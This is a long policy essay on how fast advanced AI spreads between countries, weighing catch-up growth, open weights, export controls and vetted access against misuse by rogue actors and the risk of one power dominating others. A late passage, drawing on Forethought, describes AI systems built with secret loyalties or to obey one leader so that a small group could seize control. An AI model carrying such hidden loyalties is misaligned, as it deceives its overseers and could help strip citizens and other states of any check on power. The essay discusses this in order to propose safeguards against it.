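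A constant time lag gives a constant ratio only if growth is steady. When growth speeds up, the ratio widens even if the lag stays the same. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) compares this to cyclists speeding up downhill, where a thirty-second gap becomes a longer stretch of road.

The formula should also use the lag in productive use, because output depends on it. The four months by which open models trailed closed ones is a lag in test scores, and productive use can take far longer. Coefficient Giving cites historical work by Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, who found that poor countries got the internet about six years after rich ones. Differences in how intensively countries use a technology once it arrives have been widening.

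Coefficient Giving models this second kind of lag. Machines take over a rising share of the tasks in an economy, and poor countries follow some years behind because automation takes longer to pay off there. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 a year to own and run. It saves money in Seattle, where the worker it replaces costs $65,000, but loses $48,000 a year in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, where a worker costs $2,000. If the cost of machines halves every three years, and a country's ratio of machine to labour costs is ten times the leader's, the country lags by 3 × log2(10), or about ten years.

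With a ten-year lag and growth that reaches 18% a year under full automation, average incomes in the developing world after 25 years are about a fifth of what immediate adoption would have produced. This is close to the 5.2 in the table. The lag and the growth rate are both assumptions, and Coefficient Giving acknowledges that most mainstream economists expect AI to add only tenths of a percentage point to growth. In the model, poor countries still grow much richer in absolute terms, and having a fifth of the income it might have had does not necessarily put a country under anyone else's control.

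The military gap may be larger than the gap in output. If research moved at ten times its usual pace, a six-month lag would equal five years of ordinary progress. At a hundred times, it would equal fifty years, roughly the time between Perry's paddle steamers and HMS *Dreadnought*, the battleship Britain launched in 1906. Nobody knows whether weapons development could speed up that much, since prototypes still need building and testing. But if it did, even a lag of a few months could leave a rich country unable to defend itself.

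### Whether a lead would last

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by Tom Davidson, looks at how a country could become dominant through economic growth alone. He calls the essay speculative and holds its conclusions lightly. He assumes that advanced AI would let an economy turn output into more labour, which would produce more output. An economy would then grow faster as it got bigger. He models this with the equation Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t), in which a country's growth rate is proportional to its size.

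Under that equation, a modest lead in size becomes overwhelming. If two trading blocs begin with 60% and 40% of world output, a ratio of 1.5, the larger bloc's output heads towards infinity at a certain date, which no real economy could do. The ratio is 2 halfway to that date, 6 at 90% of the way and 51 at 99%.

Trade limits who could do this. A country with a quarter of world output could not outgrow the rest, because the others could trade among themselves and form a larger economy. It would need more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States might reach that share through its lead in AI, just as Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

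Davidson takes the spread of technology more seriously as an obstacle. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, as DeepSeek partly did with R1. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn a great deal by helping, say, German manufacturers build robots in Germany. Competition would push these companies to spread the technology unless the government stopped them. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a determined and well-coordinated effort to keep the technology from spreading.

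This is good support for the idea that spread prevents dominance, but it also identifies who is most likely to prevent the spread. Forethought thinks the most likely case is a coalition of the United States and its allies that extends today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. Members of such a coalition might hesitate because they could later be excluded themselves. If 51 people out of 100 left the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson doubts this would stop them if they shared an ideology.

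#### RAND's conditions for a self-reinforcing lead

In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) uses a model of two blocs to study when a temporary lead starts to reinforce itself. The simplest version assumes that chips are plentiful and investment adjusts quickly. In that version, once the initial head start has faded, the outcome depends on x, the gap in the quality of the blocs' AI, and z, the gap in how widely they use it.

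dx/dt = λx·x + β·z

dz/dt = ρ·x + λz·z

Here β measures how much developers learn from wide use, and ρ measures how much improving AI widens its use. A negative λx measures how fast the quality gap closes as the follower copies the leader, and a negative λz measures how fast the gap in use closes. Even if both are negative, the lead grows when βρ > λxλz, because the leader learns from use faster than the follower catches up.

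In this model, faster diffusion can turn a lasting lead into a temporary one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Let β and ρ both be 0.2, so that their product is 0.04, and let λz be −0.2. If copying closes the quality gap at 10% a year, λxλz is 0.02 and the lead grows. If copying closes it at 30% a year, λxλz is 0.06 and the lead fades.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. About a fifth ended in convergence. About half reached a hundredfold gap in income within twenty years, and 96% of those had a positive λx, meaning that a lead in AI quality speeds up its own growth. This is how the model represents an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI.

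These shares shouldn't be read as probabilities, because they depend on the range Sytsma chose for λx. Values were drawn evenly from between −0.3 and 0.5, so about five-eighths of the runs assumed an intelligence explosion from the start. Only 82 of the remaining runs, which should number about 1,500, reached a hundredfold gap. On this model, a lasting lead of that size is unlikely if AI research doesn't accelerate itself, but a concern if it does.

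The simulations also suggest that the length of the head start matters less than what happens afterwards. With fast investment, lengthening the head start from 3 months to 24 months raised the share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap from 46% to 62%, but the share that converged stayed near 20%. A single early release of a good model might therefore narrow the gap without changing whether it eventually closes. Closing it requires followers to keep learning from the leader for years.

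Sytsma writes that an economic advantage of this kind "is not a claim about coercive dominance". Davidson also sets military intervention aside. So we can use their models to assess premise 2, but can learn little from them about whether a leader would try to rule anyone.

#### Whether a leader would strike first

If advanced AI spreads fast, a leader that expects to lose its advantage may hurry to use it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first country to build superintelligent AI could use threats or attacks to stop every other AI programme and so make its position permanent.

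Fast spread also gives the leader less time and makes success less likely. A two-month lead over several countries with good AI is a poor basis for attacking all of them, especially if some have nuclear weapons. So it probably lowers the risk overall, except where the leader's advantage is already enormous and everyone can see it will soon disappear.

### What published weights do not spread

Premise 3 is strongest for a country that can download a model and run it. But a download does not include chips, electricity, engineers or a competent civil service. Tugendhat argues in *The Two Empires of AI* that frontier AI needs a small number of exceptionally talented people and a great deal of energy and patient capital, and that only the United States and China have enough of all three. The Gulf states have money and energy but lack the experts, while Britain has the experts but lacks the energy.

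Unequal compute is the most serious of these problems. If two countries have the same model but one has seven times as much compute, roughly the American advantage over China, it can run about seven times as many copies. If AI systems come to do the work of researchers, programmers and intelligence analysts, publishing weights gives every country workers of the same quality, but the country with the most compute still has many more of them.

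Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows how much this could matter with a simple model of a follower that trails by six months. It improves through its own research and by learning from the leader:

follower's progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability).

In Gan's example, δ is about 0.106 a month. Learning from the leader supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first, but this contribution shrinks as the gap closes because there is less left to learn. Even if the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to close the six-month gap, or 4.4 months if it had as much compute as the leader. Gan calls the numbers illustrative, and they come from a scenario rather than measurements of real countries. Still, the mechanism seems right: spread brings a follower close to the leader fairly quickly, but the follower needs its own chips to close the rest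 of the gap.

The leader also benefits from every improvement in efficiency, through the performance effect, and can stay ahead while everyone else gets better models.

None of this matters much if a follower only needs to be strong enough to resist. To control a society, the leader has to overcome its defences, and the society can often make that too difficult or damaging to be worthwhile without matching the leader's capabilities. A country that can repair its own software, run its hospitals and ministries without foreign help and threaten serious retaliation is hard to rule, even if its economy is a tenth the size of the leader's. For some purposes, then, resisting domination takes a fixed level of capability, just as a terrorist needs only a system that is good enough. Spread helps followers reach that level even if the most advanced systems keep improving.

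Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* gives the main reason to doubt this. In cyber warfare and financial trading, one country's AI competes directly with another's, so no absolute level of capability is enough. Leicht also argues that a lag of only two months could compound if the leading country's firms use the newer AI for research, production and corporate espionage. The most important unknown here is probably whether a six-month-old model can defend a power grid against the newest one. The answer may depend on whether the network is well maintained, with old flaws already closed, or neglected.

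Leicht's fear also differs from imperialism in that he expects many countries without frontier AI to become irrelevant. They would grow at their usual pace while others pulled ahead, and they would have no say in world affairs. A hegemon that wants nothing from these countries might not bother to control them, but they still couldn't resist if it changed its mind.

### When spread deepens dependence

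A hosted AI service can spread in weeks, and every new customer gives its owner more leverage. A country that uses a foreign model in its tax office, courts and factories gets the benefits of advanced AI sooner, so its economic lag shrinks. But the country can also become easier to coerce, because losing the service would do more harm with each system that relies on it.

Governments have noticed the opportunity. The Chinese newspaper Global Times describes an American programme to export complete packages of AI hardware, models and services. The Commerce Department had reported 78 applications to the programme by July 2026. Global Times predicts "durable dependency" for countries that mainly rent AI from foreign platforms. The newspaper has an interest in saying so, but the same reasoning applies equally to countries that rent AI from China. Leicht expects that countries which prepare too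 late will accept Chinese AI infrastructure on poor terms, as some accepted Chinese loans for ports and railways under the Belt and Road Initiative.

The Global Times commentary also concedes, in a passage about the weaknesses of the American model, that cheaper and more open AI models erode monopoly profits. This supports the argument for spread, as long as people get their own copies of the models or a choice of suppliers. If everyone has an account with the same company, that company keeps control however many people have access.

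Another weakness of Premise 4 is that it treats a country as if it were one person. A government may get the AI and use it against its own citizens. In 2019, The Wall Street Journal reported that employees of the Chinese company Huawei had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied. More capable AI could read far more messages, and a government using it would need fewer human informers, who might refuse to help or reveal the spying. Coups and repression have always required many people to cooperate, so AI that does their work removes one of the checks on a ruler.

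A home-grown dictatorship may be just as bad for the people who live under it as AI imperialism, so fast spread could reduce one kind of domination by increasing another. A ruler who stays in power thanks to a foreign company's surveillance system also has to avoid angering that company's government. Empires often ruled through local princes on similar terms, and such an arrangement would meet the definition of AI imperialism if it lasted. Openly published weights remove the foreign supplier's hold over the ruler, but they don't help the people he is watching.

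### Sovereignty and the value of a fallback

The usual response to fears of dependence is "AI sovereignty". *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) finds that people use the phrase with "a kaleidoscope of meanings". South Korea and Taiwan want their own models partly because foreign models' answers to politically charged questions raise fears that outsiders will dictate local reality. Singapore's government developed SEA-LION, a family of models that outperforms leading corporate ones on Indonesian languages. Private companies also sell products under the label, which lets governments signal independence while still buying from foreign suppliers.

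Almost no country can be completely self-sufficient in AI. The Stanford and Carnegie memo suggests "AI agency" as a better name for what countries want, meaning the ability to make and carry out choices in their own interest. *Sovereign AI* (2025) describes India's approach as "managed interdependence". India keeps sensitive infrastructure at home and supports its own languages, but works with foreign AI companies and depends on imported chips.

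Open models fit this approach well because they can limit what a supplier of hosted models can demand from a country, even if they lag behind the frontier and the country rarely uses them. Suppose a hosted frontier model is worth $100 billion a year to a country, and the best open model it could run instead is worth $80 billion. If the supplier threatens to cut it off, the country would give up at most $20 billion a year, plus the cost of switching, to keep access. Without the open model, it might give up nearly the whole $100 billion.

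The calculation also shows where the protection fails. In fields where AI systems compete directly, an older model may be worth much less than 80% of the newest. Switching costs may be high if ministries have built their systems around one supplier. The country also needs to control the chips that run the open model, since it could lose access to a data centre rented from an American company in the same dispute. If the few Chinese developers behind the best open models stopped publishing new ones, the fallback would lose value as frontier models improved.

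Countries can also build their own leverage. Leicht's memo lists critical minerals, cheap energy for data centres, valuable data and markets too large for a supplier to lose. The Netherlands has ASML's lithography machines. The United Arab Emirates used its money and energy to negotiate access to American chips, which Leicht called the only semi-public success of this kind by a middle power so far. But he warns that a country may be able to use such leverage only once before its customers find other suppliers. Poor countries without these assets have the most to gain from open models, but they also have the least hardware to run them on.

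Smaller countries could also pool their purchasing power and build what the memo calls a "third stack", an alternative to the American and Chinese systems that would use open models and varied hardware. But each member would be tempted to let the others pay, and the United States might offer some of them better terms to stay out.

Leicht thinks many attempts at sovereignty will backfire. A government that makes its firms use inferior domestic AI raises their costs, then has to protect those firms from foreign competitors too. South Korea and Taiwan once protected young industries successfully, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world and planned to rejoin it. Ageing European economies that fall behind in AI would be doing the opposite. Leicht advises governments to obtain frontier AI, use it well and keep something the leaders need.

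This is a good objection to banning foreign models, but not to keeping an alternative ready. A hospital with an emergency generator still buys electricity from the grid. A government could use the best hosted models for most work, keep an open model running on its own chips for essential services, and practise switching between them. If it had done this before June 2026, losing Fable 5 would have been only an inconvenience. The cost is modest for a rich country, but the work has to be done in advance, because chips, staff and tested software are hard to get during a dispute with the country that supplies them.

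## Whether spread can be delayed for rogue actors and kept fast for everyone else

A gang planning to attack a ministry can get the same open model that the ministry keeps ready for emergencies. If the same diffusion lag applies to everyone, lengthening it gives defenders more time but leaves weaker countries further behind the leader. The table below combines the two earlier examples. The chance of attack is calculated for 200 potential attackers and defences that take three years to build. The gap is the leader's output divided by the output of a follower that started at the same size.

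| | 4-month lag | 2-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a successful attack before defences are ready | 23% | 9.5% |
| Gap in output at 3% annual growth | 1.01 | 1.06 |
| Gap in output at 18% annual growth | 1.06 | 1.39 |
| Gap in output at 100% annual growth | 1.26 | 4 |

At ordinary growth rates, the longer lag seems worthwhile, because it more than halves the chance of an attack and leaves the follower only about 5% poorer than it would have been. If output doubled every year, the same delay would raise the leader's output from about 1.25 times the follower's to four times, which might be enough to threaten the follower. But AI that could double output every year would probably also produce dangerous capabilities quickly, so the risk of an attack and the risk of falling behind would peak together. No formula can determine how much risk of attack a country should accept to stay close to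 the leader.

### Two lags instead of one

The conflict weakens if rogue actors face a longer lag than everyone else. The chance of attack depends on how soon dangerous capabilities reach rogue actors, while the gap in output depends on how soon useful capabilities reach states and firms. If rogue actors had to wait two years and everyone else only four months, the chance of attack would be 9.5% and the gap at 18% growth would be 1.06, the better figure in each column.

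Spread can be delayed for rogue actors and kept fast for everyone else partly because rogue actors and governments want different capabilities. Translation, teaching, medical advice and help with collecting taxes matter a great deal to a poor country but are of little use to a terrorist. That country could go without an AI virologist for years and lose little. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) sorts capabilities along similar lines. It recommends sharing most general planning and office skills with the public, giving hacking skills first to the people who secure critical systems, and keeping military research away from the public.

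Hacking is the difficult case, because a country's defenders need the same skill as its attackers. Rogue actors can be delayed longer than defenders only if someone vets the users, and each additional user is another way for the skill to leak. If each vetted organisation has a 1% chance per year of letting a rogue actor use its access, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 18% with 20 organisations and 87% with 200. Such a leak need not be permanent, because a developer that hosts the model can close a compromised account once it notices.

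But a supplier can threaten a country by threatening to close its hosted account. Delaying access for rogue actors while keeping it fast for everyone else therefore replaces some of the conflict over speed with a conflict over dependence. That is probably worthwhile if only a small part of AI is restricted to hosted accounts, since a country that can run open models for nearly everything else would lose little if one account closed.

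### Keeping dangerous AI from rogue actors

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose treating states and rogue actors differently. They think states can deter one another, because a state that tried to monopolise advanced AI could expect rivals to sabotage its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Terrorists are less predictable, so governments should limit what terrorists can do, as they already try to do by controlling access to uranium and nerve agents.

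Their plan has three parts. Compute security means knowing where every advanced chip is. Sellers would need licences that name the buyer, owners would report every resale, and a chip could stop working unless its supplier regularly renewed its authorisation. Information security means protecting model weights from well-funded terrorists and from employees who believe AI should be free. Safeguards on hosted models would include filters, mandatory government testing and identity checks, so that a virologist with a legitimate project could get answers that an anonymous user could not. Developers would also be presumed partly liable if somebody used their models to cause grave harm.

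Hendrycks and colleagues do not want developers to try to keep out the most capable states. They think this would take years and drive away foreign researchers, when Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. They see a far greater danger in developers publishing models that could help make weapons of mass destruction, so they want an international agreement against publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

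This plan already has two lags, since it lets other major states have capable AI, but it offers less to small countries. Its "rogue actors" include "small pariah states", and somebody has to decide which states those are. Only a country with excellent hackers or missiles can threaten to sabotage a superpower's data centres, so the deterrent does not protect countries such as Kenya or Peru.

Toner objects that any given AI capability gets cheaper to achieve every year, so permanent controls become more invasive and less effective. Hendrycks and colleagues reply, in effect, that compute matters more than anything else, and cite a correlation of over 95% between training compute and benchmark scores. This does not answer Toner's objection, because the correlation could hold even if the compute needed for any particular score were falling rapidly.

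Their proposed ban on publishing AI virologists is less vulnerable to it. If every capable developer complied, a group with a million dollars would have to wait until it could afford to train such a model itself. If the model first cost a billion dollars to train, the wait would be two and a half to six years at the estimated rates, assuming the group could also get the chips and staff. The ban would delay access to a specialised biology model much less if that model was cheap to train from the start.

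### A short delay used to build defences

Toner says her view is not so different from that of people who want to delay open releases of new capabilities by a year or two, but she objects to making the restriction permanent. She also suspects that some advocates of permanent controls are at least as worried about AI systems taking over as they are about terrorists, and talk about terrorists because it sounds more respectable. If so, they and Toner may disagree less about terrorists than they appear to.

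A delay of a year or two is also easier for weaker countries to accept than a permanent ban. But new capabilities keep arriving, and if governments delayed the spread of each one by two years, these countries would always be two years behind on whatever was restricted, even though each restriction was temporary. Delays therefore need to be short and cover few capabilities.

The main objection to a delay is that defenders may waste it. A developer loses money every month it holds back a model, but a hospital that puts off its repairs may notice nothing until somebody attacks it. Governments could attach a list of required defences to each delay, along with funding and deadlines. They could also publish how many hospitals or water companies had completed the list, which would give developers a reason to complain about the slow ones.

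Defenders also need to fix flaws faster. *Facing AI-Powered Attackers, India's AI Labs Race To Build A Sovereign Cyber*, in Outlook Business, cites an Indian study which found that attackers took an average of 745 days to exploit a newly found flaw five years ago and now take 44. After the Zero Energy test, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to deal with flaws "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine. If a hospital uses a two-year delay to clear old flaws but still takes a month to repair the next one, the delay will do little good.

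Some people think defenders can stay ahead by using newer models than attackers have. Toner expects this to work in some cases but would not rely on it alone. In software, even a delay of a few months could be useful, because defenders can use a newer model to look for the flaws that attackers would find with an older one. Newer models help less in biology, because designing a vaccine is only a small part of getting it to people.

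### Open release and protection at the point of attack

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, would put most of the effort into protecting the places that attackers target. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue against "extraordinary" government interventions, which they identify by three features: the government acts on expected rather than actual harm, the burden falls on people not responsible for the harm, and officials bypass normal democratic processes. A measure with some of these features is not necessarily wrong, but each one raises the standard of justification.

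By these criteria, the June 2026 directive was about as extraordinary as an intervention can be. The government feared misuse that had not been shown to cause harm, the burden fell on Anthropic and its customers, and a minister imposed the directive by letter. When Kapoor and Narayanan wrote, an order on voluntary testing before release was still a rumour, and they placed it low on their scale. They also consider chip export controls a modest intervention, though a poor way to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

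Their evidence comes partly from earlier panics. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have criminalized posting bomb-making instructions online. The final law covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software because it could hide criminals' messages. Courts and later administrations undid most of those restrictions. Keeping encryption from criminals would also have kept it from the people it now protects when they bank and shop online.

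They also point out that software has for years been better than people at finding certain flaws. "Fuzzers", for example, feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until it crashes. Anyone can download fuzzers, yet they have helped defenders more than attackers because defenders have fuller access to their own systems.

The comparison with fuzzers probably understates what has changed. A fuzzer finds a crash, but a skilled person then has to work out whether an attacker could use it. The newest models can do that work and carry out the rest of the attack. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and that restricting access to the most advanced systems may help in the short run.

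The biggest difficulty for their strategy, which they raise themselves, is that protecting thousands of separate targets requires laws, money and cooperation between agencies, and they do not think the American government is good at any of these. It can restrict a few AI companies much more easily. They reply that relying on restriction makes a failure worse, because a single discovery that made training cheaper could spread the capability before the country had prepared any defenses.

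This is a good reason for a government to fund defences whatever else it does, but a weaker reason to publish every model immediately, especially one that could guide someone through making a dangerous virus.

### Assured access for other countries

Under the fourth strategy, the United States could guarantee other countries access to the best AI systems for a few demanding purposes, in return for commitments on safety and security. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance and the Carnegie Endowment suggest in their memo that many countries may still want the best systems for these purposes, but could meet most of their needs with "good enough" AI.

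Parts of this arrangement already exist. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes the company giving its cyber models to NATO, the European Union's cyber agency, and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. Ukraine's digital ministry uses them to protect civilian infrastructure. Poland's response team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in widely used router software, which the manufacturer then repaired. This is a company's account of its own product, and nearly all the users it names belong to NATO or the European Union. But India's cyber agency has reportedly obtained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, so access is not confined to formal allies.

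The memo raises three problems. Other countries may not trust an American promise. Countries that have nothing the United States wants may not get an offer. And commitments about catastrophic risks may mean little to a government more worried about its informal workers losing their livelihoods.

Britain's experience shows that even a close ally faces the problem of trust. Its AI Security Institute used to test leading American models before release. Then the Trump administration reportedly told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold them until American officials had judged them secure. British ministers lobbied and got early access back, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. When asked how long the agreement would last, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that countries relying on foreign technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence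 of any outcome".

A promise would be more credible if breaking it had consequences. For example, an agreement could require several months' notice before any withdrawal, or let the customer stop sharing data or supplying minerals in response. Countries could also negotiate together. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have* (2026) argues that earlier cyber crises showed that middle powers are stronger together. A group that includes Brazil could use Brazil's energy to bargain on behalf of members that have nothing to bargain with.

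Governments may also come to care more about shared threats. In late November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said an AI-enabled attack had locked benefit claimants out of online systems. He also said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to The Guardian, as summarised in ASPI's *Early Edition* (2026). A government that has been through such an attack has its own reasons to want secure data centres and defensive AI that nobody can switch off.

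### The choices in American export policy

These arrangements depend heavily on what the United States decides to export. Winter-Levy (2024) interviewed dozens of officials, executives and researchers for *The AI Export Dilemma* and found three rival strategies.

Supporters of control would keep the best chips and model weights within a small group of close allies. They expect abrupt breakthroughs, after which even a short lead could matter enormously. They also worry that if an American company builds in a friendly country, that country's government might steal or seize what it built. And they fear that a race between two powers will become harder to manage if two or three more join.

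Supporters of diffusion would sell as widely as possible. They expect AI to transform economies over decades, as electricity did, and think countries gain more from using a technology well than from getting it first. On this view, refusing to sell mainly helps Chinese competitors. Britain restricted exports of textile machinery during the industrial revolution, which limited the market for British companies and gave other countries a chance to compete.

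Those who would trade access for concessions disagree about which ones to ask for. Lennart Heim and Cullen O'Keefe would ask only for measures related to AI, such as protecting model weights and checking who uses a data centre. Other possible demands include votes at the United Nations, military bases and better terms of trade.

The memo's idea of assured access would give the United States leverage, and its effect on AI imperialism depends on which concessions the United States demands. A country that agrees to guard its data centres gives up little and reduces a danger to itself, but it loses some control over its own affairs if it must vote as Washington wishes in order to keep its hospitals running. Both agreements might begin with the same contract for chips, so a treaty that limits in advance what the supplier may demand could matter more to the weaker country than the number of chips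 it gets.

Winter-Levy also found that negotiation can itself cause resentment. Microsoft complained about how long it took to get licences for its partnership with G42, an Emirati company, even after G42 had reportedly removed its Huawei equipment. One industry source predicted that national chip limits would become a "trustometer", a public ranking of how much the United States trusted each country. Weeks later, the Framework for AI Diffusion divided the world into three tiers.

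### Which levers exclude a terrorist but not a poor country

To slow rogue actors while keeping spread fast for everyone else, a measure has to delay a terrorist group much more than it delays a health ministry or a start-up in a poor country. The main candidates differ widely in how well they do this.

| Lever | Effect on a terrorist group | Effect on a poor country |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted access to a hosted model | Strong, until an open model catches up | Depends on who chooses the users |
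| Customer checks by cloud providers | Weak if it needs few chips | Small for ministries, larger for new firms |
| Chip quotas by country | Almost none | Potentially large, if it can afford the chips |
| Screening of materials | Strong where the attack needs those materials | Some paperwork and delay for laboratories |

Chip quotas mostly delay legitimate users and do little to delay rogue actors. The Framework for AI Diffusion would have allowed most countries roughly 50,000 H100s each, enough for 6,250 servers of eight chips. A terrorist group needs only one such server to run a very large open model. However, the poorest countries could not have afforded that many chips, so the limit would have constrained countries such as India and Poland the most.

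Cloud providers can check customers from any country, which is an improvement. Such checks are easier for a genuine ministry to pass than for a terrorist, who has to invent an identity. But a check that exempts students and small firms would also miss a group that wants only eight chips, just as the limit on rentals would. A provider could accept a recommendation from a local university or business registry, so that a new company in Ghana would not need an American bank account to qualify.

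Vetted access can be very selective, but only if the people choosing the users know whom to include. Nationality is a poor guide. The June 2026 order against foreign users would not have covered a terrorist with an American passport, yet it turned "a nationality-based restriction into a global outage", according to The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models marks a*.

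Since then, the choice of users has become more political. CNBC reported in July that the Trump administration was deciding which companies could use new frontier models, a decision that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. In the reprint, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denied that the government approves releases. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reports that companies are eager to join a "trusted partner" programme, but that people outside the administration are confused about it. An organisation in a poor country will find it especially hard to get onto a list whose rules are unclear even to American companies.

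Published criteria for access would help. A maintainer of widely used software could qualify by showing a history of repairs, and a hospital network by agreeing to let the developer log its requests. An independent body could hear appeals. The criteria would still exclude some honest people who lack the right documents, but those people would know what to provide.

Screening orders for dangerous materials is the best way to delay rogue actors without slowing everyone else, because it doesn't restrict access to AI. A vaccine laboratory in Nairobi can use any model it likes and has to identify itself only when it orders dangerous DNA. Suppliers would need to recognise laboratories outside rich countries, or legitimate orders could wait for months. Screening doesn't stop hackers, so the main selective measures against cyber attacks are vetted access and strong protection of targets.

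### When no defence will be ready in time

All four strategies work poorly against a capability that favours attackers so strongly that rogue actors have it before any defence exists. Current hacking models do not seem to be an example, since even after the Zero Energy result Haigh said that the tools to protect Britain already exist. The more worrying candidates are in biology. Scientists have warned about mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made. They would be built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, and immune systems might fail to recognise them.

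If no defence ever arrived in the invented example with 200 potential attackers, the chance of at least one successful attack would be 63% after ten years of exposure and 95% after thirty.

Defenders also have to prepare for every kind of attack, because attackers can choose which one to use. Suppose there are 20 possible kinds of catastrophic attack and governments have a 95% chance of being ready for each one. If these chances are independent, governments have only a 36% chance of being ready for all 20.

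Some people conclude that one government, or the United States and China together, must take control of advanced AI before it becomes cheap. Threats of retaliation may restrain a few states, but not thousands of anonymous people. To stop everyone else from building a dangerous system, the controller would need better AI than anyone it policed. Other people could still use AI for medicine and business, but only versions the controller had stripped of dangerous abilities.

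Some people who accept this argument add that such concentrated power might be tolerable. If AI made goods extremely cheap, even a few generous people among the controllers could keep everyone else in comfort at little cost. This partly answers the fear of poverty but not the fear of domination, because people who live well under foreign rulers they never chose and cannot remove still live under AI imperialism. Their comfort would also last only as long as the generous controllers kept their influence over the other controllers.

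The argument also moves too quickly from one dangerous capability to control of all advanced AI. If the danger is an AI virologist, governments could ban publication of such models, inspect the few developers able to train them and screen the materials an attacker would need. These measures need broad agreement, but they do not require one government to own every leading system. Complete control becomes easier to justify only if narrower measures fail and the danger is severe and close.

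Even then, control might not work for long. As training costs fell, the enforcer would have to watch ever smaller projects, which would require more informers, inspections and powers each year. The hardest case therefore seems to justify, at most, temporary control of a specific capability while scientists work urgently on a defence. If they never found one, governments would have to choose between growing surveillance and growing danger, and none of the four strategies offers a good way to avoid that choice.

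Somebody also has to decide whether the emergency is real, and in June 2026 officials and outside experts disagreed about that. A government that wants control has a reason to exaggerate the danger, and the evidence for a new weapon may be too dangerous to publish. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it uses a transparent process set out in law. A court or legislative committee that could examine secret evidence would be a sensible minimum safeguard.

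### Who would hold the control and who could restrain them

The US government is the most likely controller because the leading developers and chip designers are American, but foreigners cannot vote it out of office. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, written ten days after the June directive, argues that recent restrictions were undermining American cybersecurity and calls for a strategy that keeps allies' support. Governments that already distrust American decisions about one company's models would be much more alarmed by permanent American control of every company's models.

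If the United States and China jointly controlled the spread of advanced AI, each could object to the other's decisions. American and Chinese members of a dialogue convened by Brookings and Tsinghua University have explored whether their countries could coordinate against the misuse of AI by non-state actors. Hendrycks and colleagues cite American help in securing Russia's weapons materials after the Soviet Union collapsed as a precedent that served both countries' interests. But if the two powers could stop terrorists from building advanced AI, they could also stop India or Brazil. Each would resist domination by the other but would have no similar reason to protect everybody else.

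Control could also pass from a government to a few people inside it. Forethought describes three ways advanced AI could help them take it. AI systems that replaced soldiers and officials could be built to obey one leader, AI systems could have secret loyalties, and a small group could have exclusive access to the best tools for planning, hacking and designing weapons.

A single central project makes all this easier. No rival would have the expertise to check its systems for secret loyalties, and no competitor could win over its customers if it kept the best capabilities to itself. If the army and the civil service both used its AI, one hidden flaw would affect both. Forethought also sees advantages in a central project, including less pressure to race and better protection against theft, but it advises governments to avoid centralisation unless they need it to reduce other risks.

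When a capability is too dangerous to publish, Forethought prefers giving access to several trusted parties rather than one. These could include auditors, safety institutes, the legislature and the executive, with shared records of how each party uses the capability. This slightly raises the risk of a leak but greatly reduces the risk that one person can use the capability unobserved. Other safeguards would include preventing any individual from commanding enough military AI for a coup, buying military systems from several independent suppliers and fitting autonomous weapons with simple off-switches.

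A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards, as Forethought admits, but some are harder to remove than others. For example, a president would find it easier to dismiss an adviser than to replace three companies that each run part of the system and have contracts that forbid its use in a coup. The safeguards also have to exist before the leader has overwhelming AI, because afterwards there may be nobody strong enough to demand them.

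Most of these restraints protect citizens of the controlling country from their own government. To be protected too, foreigners need some of the power to approve or refuse. Forethought mentions the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain agreed to share work on the atomic bomb and not to use it against anyone else without each other's consent. But in 1946 Congress passed a law that ended most of the sharing, and in 1948 Britain gave up its veto over the bomb's use. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952.

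An agreement on AI would need stronger protection than that. Allied governments could hold some of the keys needed to run the most dangerous systems, host part of the computing power on their territory and place inspectors inside the project. The controller would then lose something immediately if it broke its promise. Countries without such a role would still depend on the goodwill of those that had one, so the keys would have to go to more than the controller's closest allies.
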